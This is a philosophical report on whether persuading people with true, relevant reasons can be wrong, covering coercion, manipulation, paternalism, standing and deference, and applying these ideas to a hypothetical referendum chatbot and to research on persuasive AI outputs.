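# Is It Wrong to Persuade People with Sound Arguments? Rational Persuasion by Humans and by AI

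## What it means to persuade with sound reasons

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons, which may be evidence for a belief or considerations in favour of a choice. Teachers, campaigners, lawyers and friends do it every day. Moral philosophers have mostly treated it as the acceptable kind of influence and compared coercion, deception and manipulation with it. Fewer have asked whether rational persuasion can itself be wrong, and much of their work on this has appeared since 2014. The question has become more practical now that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write arguments on demand for whoever runs them.

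In this report, a sound reason is a true consideration that actually supports the conclusion. Logicians call an argument sound only if its premises are true and its conclusion must follow from them, but few good arguments about policy meet that standard. The persuader gives the reasons, and the listener is the person whose mind the persuader hopes to change. When an AI system gives the reasons, the deployer is the person or organisation whose aims it serves.

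Suppose a city is about to hold a referendum on a charge for driving into the centre, and a campaign in favour puts a chatbot on its website. An undecided voter asks it why she should support the charge. The chatbot replies that the revenue would pay for more frequent buses on her route and that the air along her walk to work is dirtier than the law allows. When she asks about her disabled brother, who drives everywhere, it tells her that he would be exempt. All of this is true and relevant to her decision. She thinks it over for an evening and decides to vote yes. Has anyone wronged her?

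### Four conditions

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, offer a definition against which to test the case. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude, such as a belief, a desire or an intention, if:

1. the persuader brings about the change of attitude;
2. the persuader does so only by giving the listener reasons for it;
3. the listener changes her attitude because she recognises at least some of those reasons;
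4. the persuader intends all of the above.

The paper claims that the four conditions together are enough for rational persuasion, and leaves open whether each is necessary. It claims no more than this so that a case meeting all four should count as rational persuasion even for writers who never define the term. If such a case turns out to be morally wrong, nobody can then reply that it was not rational persuasion.

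The voter's case meets the first condition easily: she was undecided, and because of the chatbot she now intends to vote yes. The second needs more care. It excludes hypnosis and direct stimulation of the brain, and it also excludes threats and bribes. A bribe does give a person a reason to act, but it works by creating a new practical reason, whereas the rational persuader points to reasons that exist already. Had the chatbot offered the voter a month of free bus travel for her vote, the condition would fail. (Mitchell and Douglas make an exception for testimony. When a meteorologist announces that it will rain, she creates a piece of evidence by speaking, and this can still be rational persuasion.)

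For Mitchell and Douglas, a reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, so falsehoods do not qualify, however convincing they are. If I get you to drink a glass of poison by telling you that it is water, I have given you no reason to drink it. Mitchell and Douglas also count only reasons that the persuader states outright, which rules out subliminal images of damaged lungs but also an honest film about smoking. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, finds this too narrow because a video of a factory farm with hardly any narration surely gives its audience moral reasons, and viewers who change their minds because of it may be responding rationally. This is a good objection to the restriction as a general theory, but it does not apply to the voter's case, where the chatbot stated everything in plain sentences.

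The word "only" is the harder part of the second condition to satisfy, because real conversations mix sound reasons with other kinds of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. A chatbot that lists true facts about buses while flattering the voter on her civic spirit would be doing something similar. The case as described has no flattery, and in that respect it is simpler than most of the persuasion people will encounter.

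The third condition is that the person changes her mind because of the reasons she is given. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a caller who urges a woman to replace her phone because it is insecure. She does not care about privacy, but while listening she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new phone for that reason. The caller changed her mind while giving reasons but did not rationally persuade her. The same would be true of the voter if she had changed her mind only because the chatbot's fluency convinced her that the yes campaign was competent. Instead, the points about the buses, the air and her brother's exemption persuaded her.

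The remaining question is whether the campaign intends to persuade this particular voter. The campaign plainly wants people to vote yes, but nobody there knows that this voter exists. Mitchell and Douglas argue that a human speaker who sets out to persuade a crowd intends to persuade each person in it, and could hardly tell a convert afterwards that he had not meant to influence her. Whether this also applies to a chatbot, whose sentences nobody at the campaign wrote, is a separate question and is discussed at the end of this section.

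### Coercion, nudging, informing

The same referendum helps distinguish persuasion from neighbouring forms of influence. An employer who threatens to dismiss the voter unless she supports the charge coerces her. A friend who sulks until she gives in manipulates her, at least as most people use the word. The election office that posts the text of the measure to every household informs her, since it takes no position on how she should vote. Persuasion always aims to move someone in a particular direction, but it need not be one-sided. Mitchell and Douglas point out that a climate scientist may lay out the evidence on both sides to a sceptic, confident that the balance of evidence will be convincing.

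Nudges are subtle, non-coercive changes to the setting of a choice that aim to get people to choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes the familiar example of a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Customers see that food sooner but aren't given an argument for choosing it.

Some nudges consist entirely of true statements, which makes them hard to distinguish from rational persuasion. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on a scarce treatment that he does not intend to give her. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive it, he tells her that 10 per cent do not, knowing that people react differently to the two figures, and she declines. What he said was true and relevant, but the two statements carry the same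 information, so whatever tipped her decision was in the wording. It is at least doubtful that she acted on a reason he gave her. The third condition is needed for cases like this, because a persuader can say something true and relevant without persuading rationally.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and under some definitions the yes campaign could count as manipulative even if the chatbot told the voter the same things in exactly the same words.

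Robert Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer tries to do to the other person's state of mind. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he argues that beliefs, desires and emotions should meet certain ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit its occasion. To manipulate people is to try to make them fall short of these ideals. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he defines manipulation more simply as trying to get someone to make a mistake. He intends this definition to cover pressure as well as trickery, since he thinks manipulative pressure works only when the target acts against her own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The voter has made no mistake about the charge and the campaign did not want her to make one, so on Noggle's account she does not seem to have been manipulated.

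Sarah Buss, whom Mitchell and Douglas quote, focuses on the relationship between the two people. The manipulator treats the other person as "a character in his plot" when he ought to treat her as someone who shares his world and has plans of her own. This explains what is wrong with manipulation more than it defines it, but it is still useful here because a person could be treated this way even if every belief she formed was true. Whether the voter was treated this way depends on facts about the campaign that would not appear in the transcript of her conversation.

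Gorin goes furthest, arguing against what he takes to be the dominant view, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. He starts from Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work and not by how good they are. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that this does not follow, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

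Gorin gives two examples. In the first, a man plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To win his victim's trust, he is scrupulously honest with her until then, giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the second, a candidate for president cares only about global warming, an issue that will not win her the election. She adopts the popular position on everything else, argues for those positions well, wins, and turns to the emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. Her voters did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons, but he still thinks she manipulated them. In later work he defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

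*The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, published in *Acta Analytica*, argues that Noggle's theory survives Gorin's challenge and that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Gorin's own examples lend this some support. The honest liar's victim does not know why the liar is being honest, and the voters do not know why their candidate is running, so one can say that they did make a mistake, about the speaker. Suppose, then, that the money behind the yes campaign comes from the owner of the bus company, who does not care about clean air. The reasons the voter heard are as good as before. Gorin could call this manipulation, but Noggle could do so only if the campaign was trying to give the voter a false picture of itself.

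Whether the campaign counts as manipulation matters less than one might think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she does not want them. This seems like too much influence, but not like manipulation. If that is right, the campaign could be wrong even if it was not manipulative.

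### The standard view

Mitchell and Douglas list Gerald Dworkin, Marcia Baron and Patricia Greenspan among the philosophers who treat rational persuasion as innocent, in contrast to manipulation and coercion. The view usually rests on the idea that the listener still decides. A persuader who sticks to reasons leaves her free to weigh them, reject them or look for others, so he respects her autonomy, her capacity to run her own life by her own judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's observation that the standard analysis in medical ethics treats rational persuasion as always permissible, because appealing to someone's reason shows respect for her as an agent.

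The view that rational persuasion is never manipulative is attractive, and for most everyday argument it is surely correct. However, its defenders have not always argued for it. Gorin suspects that they often rely on a quick inference instead: manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion is fine, so nothing can be both. But whether rational persuasion is always fine is the question in dispute. Baron's own account of manipulativeness also leaves room for exceptions. She describes it as a vice of excess in how, when, to whom and for what ends one tries to influence others, and someone who only ever gives good reasons could go wrong in several of these respects. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak, for instance by letting a drunk guest drive home.

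Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can be a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is impermissible unless a stronger consideration justifies it. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because rational persuasion that is pro tanto wrong may well be justified. A pro tanto wrong differs from a prima facie wrong, which is wrong only on first appearance. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Nearly everyone thinks this is permissible. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, the emergency cancels the presumption against it and leaves nothing to regret. If it is pro tanto wrong, the emergency outweighs the wrong without removing it, and the interrogator should still prefer a method without manipulation if he has one.

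### Five ways influence goes wrong

Mitchell and Douglas ask what makes some influence wrong, rather than defining each kind of bad influence. They find five features in the literature.

- **Interference with autonomy.** The influence weakens a person's capacity to decide for herself or gets in the way when she tries to use it, as when someone buys a product under threat of assault.
- **Inducing mistakes.** This includes false beliefs, but also giving a reason too much or too little weight, or forming a wrong impression of the speaker.
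- **Disrespect.** The influencer treats the other person as less than a moral or rational equal.
- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off.
- **Lack of standing.** The influencer is not in a position, by role or relationship, to address this person on this matter. An officer who gave an immoral order cannot well blame the soldier who carried it out, even if the soldier deserves blame.

Mitchell and Douglas assume that each of the five features is wrong-making, without ranking them or defending them at length. They then look for cases that meet all four conditions of rational persuasion and also have at least one of the features. Their examples are unsolicited advice on an intimate decision, political messages that a candidate tailors to each audience, and true evidence that a speaker offers for a conclusion she knows to be false.

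In their view, the rationality of the persuasion does not make it wrong in any of these cases, but it does not prevent the wrong either. This is because the four conditions concern the means of influence, its success and the intention behind it. They do not cover who the persuader is to the listener, or what she will lose by being convinced. El-Sayed and colleagues illustrate the last point with someone who, on good general grounds, persuades a person to give a child a nutritious meal, when neither of them could have known that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child falls ill even though the reasoning respected the person who cooked.

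A defender of the standard view can reply in two ways. She can deny that one or more of the five features is wrong-making, and she is entitled to ask for an argument, since Mitchell and Douglas only assume that they are. Standing is probably the easiest to challenge because its boundaries are so vague. Or she can say that giving reasons was innocent in every case and that the fault lay in something that came with it, such as the timing or the motive. Mitchell and Douglas could agree with most of that. But this reply narrows the standard view considerably, because a persuader who wants to know whether she may go ahead has to consider her timing and motive as well as her reasons. In the voter's case, nothing so far shows that any of the five features is present, but the quality of the reasons doesn't rule them out.

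### Whether a chatbot can persuade

The fourth condition requires intention, and many philosophers doubt that a chatbot has any. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, considers three responses. The first is to drop intention from the definition of persuasion, and the second is to argue that AI systems have intentions after all. McKenna finds neither promising and prefers the third, which is to treat AI as a technology of persuasion, comparable to radio or television. The intentions then belong to the people who use the technology to persuade, not to the technology itself. The campaign therefore persuaded the voter by means of the chatbot, and the four conditions apply to the campaign.

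This works well when a deployer wants a particular result. A difficulty remains because the campaign does not know which reasons its chatbot gave, since the exchange about the disabled brother happened once, with one person. McKenna suggests that the deployer need only intend people to adopt an attitude based on reasons the technology provides, whatever those reasons are. That stretches the idea of intending to give someone a reason, though perhaps no further than applying it to a party that trains canvassers and sends them out.

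The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose assistants. Suppose the voter asks her question to an assistant that nobody set up to promote the charge, and it gives her the same facts in the same words. She changes her mind as before, but no person intended her to move in that direction. By the four conditions, nobody rationally persuaded her, and we can say at most that the output had a persuasive effect. Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether software without mental states can itself wrongfully influence people.

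El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, avoid the problem by classifying outputs instead of agents. They define rationally persuasive outputs as those likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs are likely to have such effects by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition depends on the deployer's intentions, so the general-purpose assistant falls under the first just as the campaign's chatbot does. A developer can also apply the test to a transcript without guessing anyone's motives.

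However, ignoring motives means overlooking the bus company's owner and what troubled Gorin about the candidate who argued well for policies she did not care about. The omission is reasonable for El-Sayed and colleagues, who wanted a tool for finding and reducing harm. But judging whether someone wronged the voter requires considering both the transcript and the motives of the people behind it.

Several familiar worries about AI and persuasion don't apply when the reasons are sound. Sound reasons rule out fabricated statistics and fake news, because what the chatbot said was true. They also rule out threats, bribes, subliminal messages and wording chosen to trigger a bias, which fail the second or third condition. McKenna also sets aside misinformation and misuse by bad actors, because it is easy to show why they are worrying, and asks instead about cases where many readers will like the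 result, such as a chatbot that uses genuine arguments to win support for vaccination. The voter doesn't look irrational either, since she adjusted her view to new considerations. But deception is only partly ruled out, because a campaign that says nothing false can still leave her with a false picture of the charge by carefully choosing which truths she hears.

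## Whether an argument can pressure the person who hears it

A more radical objection to the yes campaign is that arguing is itself a way of pushing people, so even a complete and fair case for the charge would have given the voter something to complain about. Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher who had earlier defended the minimal state, raised this objection against his own profession in the introduction to *Philosophical Explanations* (1981).

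### Nozick on coercive philosophy

Schmidtz (2002), in *Robert Nozick*, quotes the passage at length. Nozick observes that children think of an argument as raised voices and anger, and he asks whether philosophical argument is really so different. Its purpose is to get someone to believe something whether he wants to or not, and a strong argument "forces someone to a belief". The penalty for resisting is weak, though, since anyone who can bear the label "irrational" is free to "skip away happily maintaining his previous belief". So Nozick pretends to look for something stronger. Leaving the other person with no possible answer would not be enough, because he might just sit there smiling. Nozick suggests that perhaps philosophers need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain and kill anyone who refuses the conclusion.

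There is a serious complaint behind this joke. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Explaining Nozick* (1982), Nozick asks whether forcing people to believe things is "a nice way to behave toward someone". He thinks we cannot improve a person by making him believe something against his will, just as we cannot force him to be free. Ross Levatter, who wrote the review, takes Nozick at his word and points out that Nozick's early essay "Coercion" already used the term very broadly. Levatter assumes that Nozick does not want anyone jailed for arguing with him. On this reading, people should avoid coercing others by argument even where nobody should prohibit it, which is close to calling it a pro tanto wrong.

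Nozick's remark about improvement may give a teacher or a moral philosopher a good reason to stop trying to win, because winning would defeat their purpose. It matters less here because the yes campaign wants the voter's vote, not her improvement, and a compelling argument would serve that purpose very well. If the campaign did something wrong by arguing, it must be because the argument forced her to accept its conclusion.

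Nozick's alternative was to offer explanations where other philosophers offer proofs. He asks how something such as free will is possible, given the considerations that seem to rule it out. Boston Review's *Philosophical Explanations*, a review of the book, describes a philosopher who no longer tries to refute the sceptic and only wants to satisfy himself that he can keep his beliefs with integrity. According to *Introduction* (2002), which opens a journal issue on Nozick, he wanted theories that help people understand a phenomenon better, and did not aim to establish one view. Nozick imagined a book that could not convince everybody and "wouldn't try". It would guide its reader gently, only as far as he was ready to go, and he might go further on a second reading.

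Nozick admitted that he had not managed to write that book. As Boston Review points out, he presents plenty of arguments, some as technically imposing as any in the field. This is hardly surprising, because an explanation of how free will is possible is only worth having if its steps hold up, and a reader who wonders whether they do will want an argument.

Avoiding argument probably doesn't reduce the pressure on people either. In a later book, *Socratic Puzzles*, Nozick describes an experiment in which people estimate someone's height by saying how far it is from a benchmark. Those who start from five feet give lower estimates than those who start from six, although the benchmark should make no difference. He thinks that people who approach a topic through another person's theory are similarly pulled towards its conclusions, even when they reach different ones. A gentle explanation also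 provides a benchmark, which may be harder to notice than an argument's because there are no premises to reject.

Schmidtz adds that people's own earlier thinking also influences them, and quotes Nozick's regret that most of us are guided through life by a picture of the world we formed when young. If so, a voter whom a campaign left alone would still be guided by those early views. An argument from somebody else is one of the few things that could weaken their influence.

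### The argument in steps

Nozick does not set out his complaint formally. To show that arguing is wrong, and not merely unpleasant, it would have to go something like this:

1. People do not choose their beliefs. Someone who sees that certain considerations establish a conclusion cannot then decide to reject it.
2. A compelling argument gets the listener to see this, and so leaves her no option but to believe.
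3. Deliberately taking away someone's options, whether or not she wants to lose them, is coercive.
4. Coercion is pro tanto wrong.
5. So it is pro tanto wrong to persuade someone with a compelling argument.

The first step is plausible. If someone offered the voter a thousand pounds to believe that her city has no buses, she could not do it, however much she wanted the money.

The second step is true of very few arguments. According to Boston Review, philosophy has no substantive result with the standing of a major theorem in mathematics, and traffic policy is no closer to having one. McKenna says more generally that a good argument may make it rational for people to change their minds but does not compel them to. The voter could accept everything the chatbot told her about the buses, the air and her brother, and still vote no because she thinks roads should be free. At most, the case was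 compelling on individual points. For example, once the chatbot had shown her the clause that exempts disabled drivers, she could hardly go on believing that her brother would have to pay.

The third step fails for exactly these points. Someone who opens the curtains on a wet morning leaves everyone in the room no option but to believe it is raining. Nobody loses any option except believing it is dry while looking at the rain. If that is coercion, coercion is often unobjectionable, and the fourth step is false.

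The employer who threatens to dismiss the voter creates a new reason, as someone offering a bribe does, whereas the chatbot mentioned an exemption that was already in the measure. A threat also works on people who think it unjust, but a reason doesn't persuade someone who considers it and finds it bad. McKenna, following Vid Simoniti, describes a style of persuasion that relies only on "the force of the better argument". That force depends on the listener's own assessment of the argument, so the word "force" is misleading if it suggests a threat.

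A defender of Nozick could reply that argument is worse than a threat. The threatened employee votes yes but can still think what she likes, while the voter who hears a compelling argument loses even her private opinion. The reply has some merit, and it may explain why losing an argument about something important can feel like an intrusion. But it assumes that a belief is more one's own when reasons cannot change it. On many accounts of autonomy the opposite is true, because governing oneself largely means being moved by reasons one appreciates.

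Nozick's own theories support this. In the same book, he argues that knowledge is belief that tracks the facts, roughly meaning that the person would have believed something else if the facts had been different. He gives a parallel account of free will, in which a free action tracks what is best. By that standard, a voter whose choice responds to what the charge would do is closer to acting freely than one who would have made the same choice whatever she learned. Hearing sound reasons from other people is one ordinary way that choices come to track the facts or what is best.

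Only the part of Nozick's complaint about the label "irrational" survives. A student who gives in during a seminar because everyone is looking at him is under real pressure from the people in the room. George Tsai, whom McKenna quotes, distinguishes the rational pressure of reasons from the pressure that someone exerts by giving them. The second kind depends on who is arguing and what they can do to a listener who disagrees. A parent or an employer can exert a lot of it, even when their reasons are excellent.

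### Whose judgement decides

Terry Price, in *Leadership and the Ethics of Influence* (2020), raises a worry about persuasion that applies even if people can resist arguments. Galley (2026) reports this worry in *The Ethics of Persuasion* and then tries to answer it. A persuader gives people reasons to think about, but he also wants them to accept his view, so he has decided in advance where their thinking should end. Price fears that people will defer to the persuader, adopting his view because he holds it and not because they appreciate the reasons for it, so that his judgement replaces theirs.

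Galley illustrates the worry by contrasting persuasion with teaching, which on one view gives students a chance to learn without steering them to any specific conclusion. The contrast seems overdrawn. An arithmetic teacher wants her pupils to conclude that seven eights are fifty-six, and she has not replaced their judgement with hers if they can see why it is true. If aiming at a conclusion is harmless when the listener understands the reasons for it, Price's objection depends on how often listeners defer without understanding the reasons.

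Deference is often sensible. Galley gives the examples of believing a botanist about how plants react to heavy metals and asking a petrol station attendant the way back to the main road. He thinks deference becomes a problem with what he calls identity-constituting beliefs, those that do most to shape who a person is, such as beliefs about morality, family and career. To explain why, he borrows Sarah McGrath's distinction between transparent evidence, which shows why a claim is true, and opaque evidence, which shows only that it is true. A student whose exam asks her to prove a theorem can be fairly sure that the theorem is true, because examiners rarely ask for proofs of false ones, but her evidence is opaque. If she works out the proof, she has transparent evidence as well.

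In Galley's example, Jillian believes she should go to medical school only because her father believes it. Her evidence is opaque, so she has no reasons of her own to examine or revise. Galley argues that even if her father is right, a large part of her life will rest on a decision she did not really make.

Galley describes two ways a persuader might bring about deference like Jillian's. In both, a mother, Agnes, wants her daughter Olivia to become a vegan. In the first, which Galley calls blunt deference, Agnes presents a large amount of scientific evidence. She doubts that Olivia will see why it supports giving up animal products completely rather than eating less of them, but she does not much care as long as Olivia is persuaded. In the second, which he calls subtle deference, Agnes wants Olivia to understand and would be disappointed if she became a vegan just to please her mother. She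 is happy to explain the evidence, but she will not listen to counterarguments because she considers them a waste of time.

Galley argues that the first Agnes is not engaged in rational persuasion, since a rational persuader expects the listener to appreciate the reasons. The second Agnes does engage in rational persuasion, but in his view she does not threaten Olivia's autonomy, because Olivia still has to judge the evidence for herself. He thinks she goes wrong by adopting an "authoritative air", expecting Olivia to take her reasons seriously but refusing to do the same in return. Galley relies on Colin Marshall's idea of "rationality respect", which requires people to give each other reasons, point out each other's mistakes, and be open to learning from each other. He allows the authoritative air when the speaker has real authority, as scientists do about the natural world.

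This explains well what is wrong with the second Agnes. It is less convincing as an answer to Price, because it depends largely on the definition. If influence counts as rational persuasion only when the persuader expects understanding, rational persuasion never aims at deference. But Price was worried about a risk, and Galley accepts that it exists, since Olivia might defer even though Agnes hoped she would understand. He calls this inadvertent deference and blames neither of them for it. Or Olivia might defer deliberately, treating her mother's wishes as reasons in themselves, which Michael Garnett compares to having one's life ghostwritten.

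Galley seems too lenient towards Agnes in the inadvertent case. Suppose Agnes has seen Olivia give in ten times at the sight of a graph, and Olivia could never explain it afterwards. The eleventh time, Agnes may sincerely hope that Olivia will understand, but she has good reason to expect her to defer, and she could easily slow down and ask Olivia to explain the graph back to her. Her intentions may show that she isn't manipulating her daughter, but not that she is taking enough care. An organisation that argues with thousands of people has even less excuse, since it can find out how many of them understood what they heard.

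### When the chatbot has an answer to everything

Suppose the voter had argued with the campaign's chatbot. She says that the charge will hurt cleaners who start work before the buses run, and the chatbot immediately gives her the timetable of a new night service that the revenue would pay for. She says that the shops in the centre will lose customers, and it tells her what happened to trade in cities with similar charges. She tries several more objections and gets a prompt, true and relevant answer to each, until after twenty minutes she has nothing left to say.

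The chatbot seems to have no authoritative air. Unlike Agnes, it takes up every objection and never tells the voter to stop arguing. But Marshall's requirement also includes being open to learning, and it is hard to see who is learning anything here. The chatbot may concede a point, but if nobody at the campaign reads the conversation, the concession changes neither the campaign's case nor what the next voter is told. A human canvasser cannot rewrite the measure either, but she might go home with doubts of her own, or tell the organisers that people keep asking about the early shift. The campaign could partly remedy the problem by reading voters' objections and correcting its case when they are good.

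She can also suspend judgement, which is in one respect easier than it would be with a person. Nobody is watching, so the penalty Nozick described has almost disappeared, and she can close the window without offending anyone. She doesn't have to agree just because she has run out of objections. A case that survives a dozen objections does deserve somewhat more confidence than one nobody has challenged. But she had no time to prepare and has heard only one side, so her failure to answer on the spot is much better evidence about her skill in debate than about the charge. The no campaign may have a good reply to the point about the shops, or she may think of one herself the next morning.

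In McGrath's terms, the voter's defeat is opaque evidence. If she now supports the charge because she has seen that the cleaners will have a bus, the campaign has rationally persuaded her. If she supports it because she lost the argument, she has deferred, and Mitchell and Douglas's third condition fails even though every reason she heard was sound. The transcript might be identical in both cases, and only the voter could say which one describes her, though she might not be sure. How often people give in because they lost the argument is an empirical question.

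A chatbot's fast replies probably make the listener more likely to feel pressured. A human opponent sometimes has to say that he doesn't know or needs to look something up, which reminds her that the matter is still open. A chatbot that never hesitates doesn't give her that reminder, so she has to keep it in mind herself. A developer could help by having the chatbot say which objections are hardest to answer, or suggest that she hear the other side before deciding. This would come fairly close to Nozick's ideal of a guide whose reader moves only when he is ready. However, a political campaign has little reason to build such a chatbot a week before a vote.

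Talking with the chatbot changes even a voter who suspends judgement. If Nozick is right about benchmarks, after twenty minutes she will have learned to think of the charge in terms of buses and clean air. She may still vote no, and explain to her friends that the buses would not have been worth it.

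## When offering reasons is disrespectful or out of place

The voter started the conversation about the driving charge herself, and the charge was for the whole city to decide. If either had been different, she might have had grounds to complain, however strong the arguments were. Residents may canvass one another about a referendum because the result affects all of them. Few people think residents may do the same about her marriage or career, even with equally good reasons.

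### Good reasons as paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good because one trusts one's judgement over theirs. Hiding a friend's cigarettes is a typical example. George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving reasons can also be paternalistic, even though explaining what smoking does to the lungs usually counts as the respectful alternative.

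In Tsai's main example, Peter learns that several law schools and doctoral programmes in philosophy have accepted his daughter Claire. She has another month to decide. Peter wants her to choose law and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, the labour market outlook and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He makes his preference clear, and he is not open to her changing his mind.

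As Galley sets out the argument, Tsai gives three conditions that are together enough to make rational persuasion paternalistic:

1. the persuader acts out of distrust of the listener's capacity to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her well-being;
2. he conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly;
3. he intrudes on her deliberation, which prevents the independent engagement with reasons that a self-determined decision requires.

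Peter meets all three conditions. He conveys the distrust through his timing. With a month to go, he would hardly need to give Claire a dossier that evening if he expected her to gather the evidence herself.

It is harder to see how the advice intrudes, because Claire has more information than before and can still choose philosophy. Tsai answers that working through a decision unaided has a value of its own. Early advice can impede what he calls, in a phrase Mitchell and Douglas quote, a "purer, more direct engagement" with the reasons that matter most. They draw a comparison with a teacher, who does well to withhold her view of a philosophical idea at first so that her students can consider the idea before they consider her opinion.

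If Claire spent a week thinking alone, she would learn something about what she cares about from which considerations occurred to her first and which kept coming back. Once she has read Peter's figures, salaries will be near the top of her list whether or not she would have put them there. That makes it harder for her to learn what she cares about, but the loss is limited. She probably knew her father's opinion of philosophy before she applied, so her thinking was never going to be free of his influence. The value of thinking alone is also easily outweighed. If the law schools wanted an answer by midnight, or if Peter had just heard that one of the philosophy departments was closing, he should tell her at once.

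In a later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai separates two objections to paternalism that often occur together. One is that the paternalist insults people by treating them as unable to look after their own interests, and the other is that he takes over something that is theirs to control. A persuader can do either without the other. A father who thinks highly of his daughter may still keep discussing her decision with her for a month because he enjoys the subject. Another may sneer at his daughter while leaving the decision entirely to her.

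### Too early, too late, too distant

Mitchell and Douglas extend Tsai's argument with a case about standing, one of the five features that they think can make influence wrong. Bertha has just discovered that she is pregnant. She did not plan the pregnancy and does not feel ready to be a mother, but she has always wanted children and has some moral qualms about abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, hears about this and knows which option she would choose. She has very good reasons for it, which she is sure Bertha would find convincing. Mitchell and Douglas never say which option it is, because they are asking whether Alice should offer an opinion at all when Bertha has not asked for one.

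Suppose Alice offers her reasons on the day Bertha finds out, when the decision is important but not urgent and Bertha has had no chance to think. Tsai's objections apply here much as they do to Peter. Mitchell and Douglas add that Alice interferes with Bertha's control over when to deliberate, since Bertha may have wanted to let the news sink in first. They also argue that Alice might harm Bertha by leading her to make a choice she would have rejected if she had really engaged with the matter herself. Bertha would then be worse off by her own standards, even if she never realized it.

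Suppose instead that Alice speaks three weeks later, after Bertha has decided and has either made an appointment or told her partner that they are going to be parents. Alice has not deprived Bertha of the chance to think unaided, because Bertha has already done her thinking. The likely harm now is that Bertha will start to doubt a decision she has committed herself to, and then her ability to make such decisions at all. Mitchell and Douglas think late advice is even more disrespectful than early advice, because it implies that Bertha did choose wrongly, not merely that she was likely to.

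That seems doubtful. People can think a friend got one decision wrong and still think highly of her judgement, whereas someone who steps in before she has begun seems to expect little of her in general. Late advice is objectionable mainly because it hurts and is often useless. If Alice knew that the clinic had given Bertha a wrong test result, the appointment would be a reason to speak sooner.

Suppose Alice gets the timing right but barely knows Bertha. She may still give offence by saying something that a close friend could say at the same moment without offending. Mitchell and Douglas explain this partly by what friends know. A friend is likely to understand what Bertha values most, have her interests at heart and remember the mistakes she tends to make. If this were the whole explanation, a stranger who knew enough about Bertha would have as much standing to offer her reasons as her friend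 does.

Tsai rejects that conclusion. He argues that the relationship itself matters because the same act means different things depending on who performs it. A question about someone's health can be affectionate from a friend and creepy from an acquaintance. Friends have also shown each other their weaknesses, so a friend who acts on one is responding to something the other chose to reveal. But Tsai does not think closeness excuses everything. He notes that young adults can experience their parents' loving attempts to help as a threat to their independence, which is roughly Claire's situation.

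Mitchell and Douglas admit that all of these boundaries are vague. They also think presentation matters. If Alice offers her view as a suggestion and makes clear that the choice is Bertha's alone, she can speak a little too soon, or be a little less close to Bertha than she should be, without doing wrong. An invitation matters much more than tact. If Bertha turns to Alice on a long train journey and asks what she would do, most of the objections no longer apply, even though Alice is still barely more than a stranger.

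### What the listener wants

Whether the listener invited the reasons matters a great deal, and may be the whole issue. Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable paternalism, but disagrees about why. On Davis's reading, Tsai thinks such persuasion is wrong because it damages the value of the listener's life. Davis thinks it is wrong because it is against the listener's will.

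Davis's account is simpler than Tsai's and works better in several cases. If Claire had asked her father for everything he could find by that evening, she would have no complaint about the dossier, although it would interrupt her independent thinking just as much. If she had asked him to stay out of it, even a single statistic would be an intrusion, even if it improved her decision and her life. Davis's account also covers late advice, which Tsai's point about unaided engagement does not.

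This account has more trouble with people who have not said what they want. Bertha never told Alice to keep out, and may not have considered that Alice would have an opinion. One could reply that Bertha would have objected if asked, but then the persuader needs a way to tell what people would object to, and will probably rely on timing and relationship. *Internal and External Paternalism* endorses a broader definition, under which interference can be paternalistic if it goes against a person's will, lacks their consent, or is contrary or indifferent to their values and preferences. Alice seems to fit the last condition, because she never wondered whether Bertha wanted to discuss the matter.

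Going against the listener's will doesn't explain the insult either. Suppose Claire does ask for her father's arguments, and he delivers them slowly, in short words, checking after each that she has followed. She would be right to resent this even though he is doing what she asked. Davis seems to have the better account of intrusion, but the insult needs a separate explanation.

### Whether the reasons are at fault

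One can also resist Tsai by granting that Peter behaves badly but denying that this shows anything about rational persuasion. In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. He also argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic. Epistemic paternalism is, roughly, interfering in other people's inquiry for their own epistemic benefit, for example to give them truer or better supported beliefs. In the abstract of a 2022 talk with the same title, Bondy granted that Tsai was "on to something important" about paternalistic uses of reasons.

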